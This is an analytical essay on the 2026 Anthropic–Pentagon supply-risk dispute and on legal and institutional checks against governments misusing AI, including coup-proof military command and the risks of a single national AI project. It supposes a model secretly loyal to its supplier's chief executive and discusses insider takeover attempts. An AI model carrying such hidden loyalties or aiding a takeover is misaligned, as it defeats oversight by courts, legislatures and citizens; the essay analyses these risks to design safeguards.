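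Neither reading requires one side to control the other. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's side said at the May hearing that the government could choose not to buy a model that failed to meet its needs. Lin's ruling also leaves the Department free to choose another supplier. The remaining dispute is over how much harm the government may do to a company beyond taking its own business elsewhere.

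Most of the pressure came from that extra harm. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year if the Department spent it evenly. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least 20 times as much. A company willing to lose a contract over a principle may not be willing to lose its other customers too.

The power to exclude a supplier is still worth having. Suppose a defence ministry found signs that a supplier's model secretly obeyed the supplier's chief executive. The ministry would need to remove the model quickly, without first proving why anyone had tampered with it, and the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act would let it do so. Unfortunately, the same reading also covers a supplier that openly writes its limits into a contract. Henderson's reading requires deception, so it would cover only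 the first supplier, whose model's loyalty is dangerous because it is hidden. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words pointed elsewhere.

A test for concealment would miss a supplier that openly threatened to withdraw during a war. The ministry could better answer that threat with its ordinary power to end the contract and buy elsewhere, provided it has another supplier ready.

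### Limits on a government's own AI

A dispute with a supplier shows only one way a government can misuse its position. It could also build its own models or find a supplier that agrees to everything. The EU's bans on particular uses exempt national security, so limits on a government's own AI have to come mainly from national law. Forethought and others have proposed several such limits.

One limit is a ban on using state AI for partisan ends, such as drafting a ruling party's attack advertisements or picking which of its critics to audit. In the United States, the Hatch Act similarly restricts political activity by federal employees, and the Office of Special Counsel enforces it. But the act exempts the president and vice-president, and President Trump dismissed the office's head in February 2025. A ban on partisan uses of state AI would need an enforcer whom the president cannot remove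 so easily, such as an independent election commission with access to the logs of government systems.

The ban's scope would also be hard to define. A ministry may legitimately use AI to explain a new benefit to the public, even if the explanation helps the party that introduced it. Officials could claim that almost anything was public information, or call a critic's model partisan. The ban would be easiest to enforce against acts that no neutral official needs to perform, such as selecting people for tax audits by party membership.

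A second proposal would stop any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. The legislature would have to set the limit, and the armed forces would build it into their command systems, with outside testers checking the work. The limit may need to be low. If a tenth of the force can win while the rest stands by, dividing the force equally among five commanders would still leave each with more than enough for a coup. With 50 commanders, a coup would need at least five of them.

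Even then, all 50 may answer to the same head of state. The systems would therefore have to refuse plainly illegal orders from anyone, and using them against people at home would have to require approval from outside the chain of command. Divided command is slow, which matters in a missile attack, but a government rarely needs to send armed robots into its own capital within seconds. This limit is most likely to fail in an emergency, real or invented, when the head of state suspends it.

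### Why several suppliers may not be enough

If a government buys from several companies, no single supplier can control the whole force through a secret loyalty. Legislators can require this as a condition of the defence budget, and public auditors can check whether the suppliers are independent. But having several suppliers can make it easier for a government to get round one company's refusal. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

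Suppose each supplier independently has a 50% chance of refusing to help with an abuse.

| Suppliers | Chance that refusals stop the abuse if any one supplier can do the job | Chance that refusals stop it if the job needs every supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6% | 94% |

If the government can replace one supplier with another, adding suppliers makes a company's refusal a weaker check. Adding them strengthens the check only if the government needs them all, for example because one company's models operate the drones and another's test whether each order is legal. That arrangement would give companies the veto that Hegseth objected to. A legislature could reduce the objection by requiring the arrangement only for the use of force at home.

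The suppliers may not be independent either, because they may rent computing power from the same cloud company or fear the same punishment. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. After one company loses its place, its replacement is probably well under 50% likely to refuse.

### Oversight by legislatures and courts

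Legislatures can refuse money, demand information and change the law. In the Anthropic case, Congress had already required in the defence statute that the Secretary tell its committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that contained no such discussion, and Congress did not ask for more. A duty to report achieves little when the legislative majority supports the official who makes the report. Giving the minority party its own right to demand documents would help, as would making a designation lapse if the report is incomplete.

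Courts acted faster. Lin blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act because it did not want judges managing how the Department obtained AI during an active conflict. The Department's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed before the court ruled on the merits.

Judges also can't act until someone brings a case. Anthropic had the money to sue and a clear injury. If it had agreed to mass surveillance, neither party to the contract would have had a reason to sue, and the people under surveillance would probably not have known. Oversight of cooperative suppliers therefore has to come from inspectors who can investigate without a complaint and from employees who are legally protected when they report what they see.

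### One national project or several

Merging all frontier AI development into a single project under a government would eliminate some of these problems but make others much worse. The strongest reason to merge is security. Guards and counterintelligence officers would have one set of buildings, staff and model weights to protect. Fewer copies of a dangerous model would exist, so fewer could leak. Domestic companies would no longer race one another, and the project could pause to test a model without losing customers to a rival.

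The drawback is that a single failure could affect everything. One stolen copy would contain the country's best work, and a secret loyalty in one model could spread to every system built from it. No domestic competitor would have a comparable model with which it might detect the tampering or help the courts resist the person in charge.

Merging projects reduces the number of people who could attempt a takeover from inside one. If five projects become one and each leader is equally likely to try, the expected number of attempts falls by four-fifths, but the overall danger falls only if each attempt becomes less than five times as likely to succeed. For example, if an attempt has a 4% chance of success when four rivals are watching, the merged project is safer only if its leader's chance is below 20%. Nobody knows these probabilities, but a leader with no rivals and the state's security services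 nearby could well have a higher chance than that.

In the Anthropic dispute, outsiders learned about the demand for unrestricted use because a separate company refused it, published its reasons and sued. Inside a national project, the same disagreement would be between an official and a subordinate, probably under secrecy rules. Forethought's advice to avoid a merger unless other risks make it necessary therefore seems sound. A government can get much of the security benefit by setting common standards for several companies and guarding their data centres, while leaving their management separate. If the risk of theft by a hostile state made a merger necessary, the legislature should set the conditions for breaking up the project before it begins, when its leaders have less power to resist them.

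### Spreading authority among people, state, firms and AI

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats some AI systems as holders of power in their own right and proposes spreading authority among people, the state, enterprises and AI systems so that no group dominates the others. This extends the principle behind the separation of powers beyond government and rules out a national project that would put the state, the leading firms and their models under one command.

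The events of 2026 support part of the idea. A firm resisted a ministry, and outsiders filed briefs supporting the firm, including employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges. But the most effective resistance came from inside one of the four groups, the state, when a court stopped the president's order. Another court then sided with the Department. Firms were also divided, since one refused the Department's terms and another signed a deal with it. Giving "enterprises" a share of authority would not have settled which enterprise should use it. Divisions within each group may matter at least as much as the balance between groups.

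The claim that AI systems can hold their own authority is harder to accept. A military model that refused to fire on a parliament would check the government's power, and that check may be necessary once few soldiers remain. But the refusal would come from the model's training, and whoever controlled the next round of training could remove it. The D.C. Circuit's majority likewise treated Claude's behaviour as something Anthropic does to the product. An AI system's restraint is therefore only as independent as the process that sets it. If one company or ministry chooses a model's principles, counting the model as a separate holder of power counts that company or ministry twice. The proposal would work better if the principles for military and government models were public, and if changing them required the agreement of the supplier, the legislature and an outside tester.

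### Checks on officials' discretion

Even a government that accepts all these limits must let officials decide who gets a contract, who has broken a rule and how serious the breach was. Four checks can make that discretion harder to abuse, and the Anthropic case tested each to some extent.

When criteria are published, a company knows in advance what it can lose a benefit for. Both statutes in the case had published criteria, and the outcomes differed largely because one list of forbidden conduct was broader than the other. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the broader reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Criteria should also list what officials may not consider, including public criticism and an open refusal to accept a contract term. The same should apply when officials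 grant benefits, because a ministry that can grant export licences or antitrust assurances for unstated reasons can punish a critic by never replying to the application.

An appeal is most useful before the penalty takes effect. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from August 2026 about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The government must first notify the organisation, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply, unless it can show a particular need for urgency. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Michael was mistaken about remote access to Claude, an error that a reply could have corrected in a day. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless held that any lack of notice did no harm, because the Department later considered and rejected the company's objections. An official who has already announced a "final" decision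 on social media is unlikely to read objections with an open mind, so someone else should conduct any later hearing.

Expiry dates require the government to act if it wants to keep a restriction in place. The designation under the defence statute was permanent, and Anthropic had 30 days to appeal. If it had expired after 90 days unless the Department renewed it with fresh evidence, the Department would have had to explain in June why it still considered Anthropic a risk when other agencies were adopting the company's newest model. Renewal could become a formality, but that would be less likely if a different official had to approve each renewal and a judge had to approve any extension beyond a year.

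Finally, the people who negotiate with a company should not decide whether to punish it, because a negotiator who can declare the other side a security threat can use that power as leverage. The Department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract, and said that a reorganisation had given his office the job.

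Separate bodies are slower and may contradict each other, and separating them offers little protection if one president can dismiss the heads of both. The contracting agency should therefore keep the power to stop its own payments when a supplier breaks the terms, since that response is quick and limited. Any measure that affects the supplier's business with others should require a decision by a body whose members serve fixed terms. In an emergency, that body could confirm or cancel the measure within a few days.
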